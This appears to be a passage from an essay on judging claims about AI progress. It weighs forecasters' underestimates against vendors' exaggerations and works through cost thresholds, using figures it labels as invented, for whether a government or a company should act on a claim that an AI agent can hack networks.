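The forecasting record suggests that readers who expected less from AI in general because they distrusted companies would have made less accurate predictions. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests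 reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress by wide margins. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. That forecast was off by 3.5 in log-odds, more than the entire lead Microsoft first claimed for AI over doctors. Most forecasters expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

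Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has reason to favor this conclusion. But he publishes his own errors, and most of them came from being too cautious. The period also matters, because 18 months of fast progress will make cautious people look bad, while a slowdown would favor them.

Another record is more favourable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecast was 20 points too low. The one-year forecasts were reasonably accurate overall, and the clear misses were all too low.

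These records are consistent with the case table because sellers exaggerated how their systems compared with people at a given moment, while forecasters underestimated how fast the systems would change. A discount is appropriate for the sellers' comparisons but not for the forecasts of progress. A forecaster can sensibly halve a claim from 2025, but using the result as a prediction for 2027 would be a serious mistake.

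A year of AI progress can outweigh a vendor's whole exaggeration, even allowing for bigger budgets. On the freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% between October 2025 and November 2026, a gain of 3.3 in log-odds, part of which came from bigger budgets. Correcting Microsoft's comparison for everything that changed on the journal cases took off 1.0 in log-odds. But newer models don't always score higher, as with o3 and GPT-5 on diagnosis, so the correction for date has to come from the same kind of task.

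The dates in leaders' forecasts need correcting. If an executive says in December 2026 that a system will do some job within six months, Todd's rule gives June 2027 to June 2028. The rule shouldn't be applied to forecasts about the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

### The same claim in a safety rule and a staffing decision

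Forecasters want the most accurate number, but policymakers also have to consider what happens if that number is wrong. A policymaker may therefore reasonably act on a claim that a forecaster thinks is probably false.

Take the claim that an AI agent can break into company networks as well as a strong professional. A government might respond by requiring laboratories to vet customers before giving them the agent. A company might respond by replacing its human penetration testers. Let F be the yearly cost of acting if the claim is false, and M the yearly cost of *not* acting if it is true. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the claim is above

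F / (F + M)

The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Vetting rule | Replacing the testers |
|---|---|---|
| F, cost of acting on a false claim | $10 million | $5 million |
| M, cost of ignoring a true claim | $200 million | $1 million |
| Probability needed to act | 4.8% | 83% |
| Expected yearly result of acting, if the probability is 40% | Gain of $74 million | Loss of $2.6 million |

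Even if the government and the company read the same study, apply the same corrections and agree on 40%, the government should still adopt the safety rule and the company should still keep its testers. In effect, the government should base its rule on the high end of the plausible range for what AI can do, and the company should base its staffing decision on the low end.

This reasoning is open to abuse. A laboratory that publishes an alarming result often also supplies the estimate of the harm, and may gain from the rule. M therefore needs its own discount. In this example, cutting M from $200 million to $20 million would raise the threshold only to 33%, and the rule would still be justified. At $10 million the threshold would be 50% and the rule would no longer be justified. F can also be larger than it looks, because vetting delays defenders who want to use the same agent to test their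 own networks.

The costs also determine who should wait for better evidence. Suppose an independent evaluation would take six months. By waiting, the government would give up an expected $40 million of protection to avoid $3 million of unnecessary cost, so it should adopt the rule now, with an expiry date, and commission the evaluation in the meantime. The company would give up $200,000 of expected savings to avoid $1.5 million of expected losses, so it should run the trial first.

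Some safety decisions need a high threshold. If a regulator is asked to *remove* a protection because AI has become so good, as Emanuel and his co-authors propose for some medical tasks, then acting on a false claim is the dangerous mistake, so F is large and the regulator should use the low end of the range, as the company did. Some staffing decisions, in turn, need only a low threshold. A small firm that has never been able to afford a penetration test has no testers to lose, and a clinic with no doctor for 100 miles isn't choosing between MAI-DxO and a team of specialists. For them F may be little more than the price of the software and the time somebody spends checking its answers.
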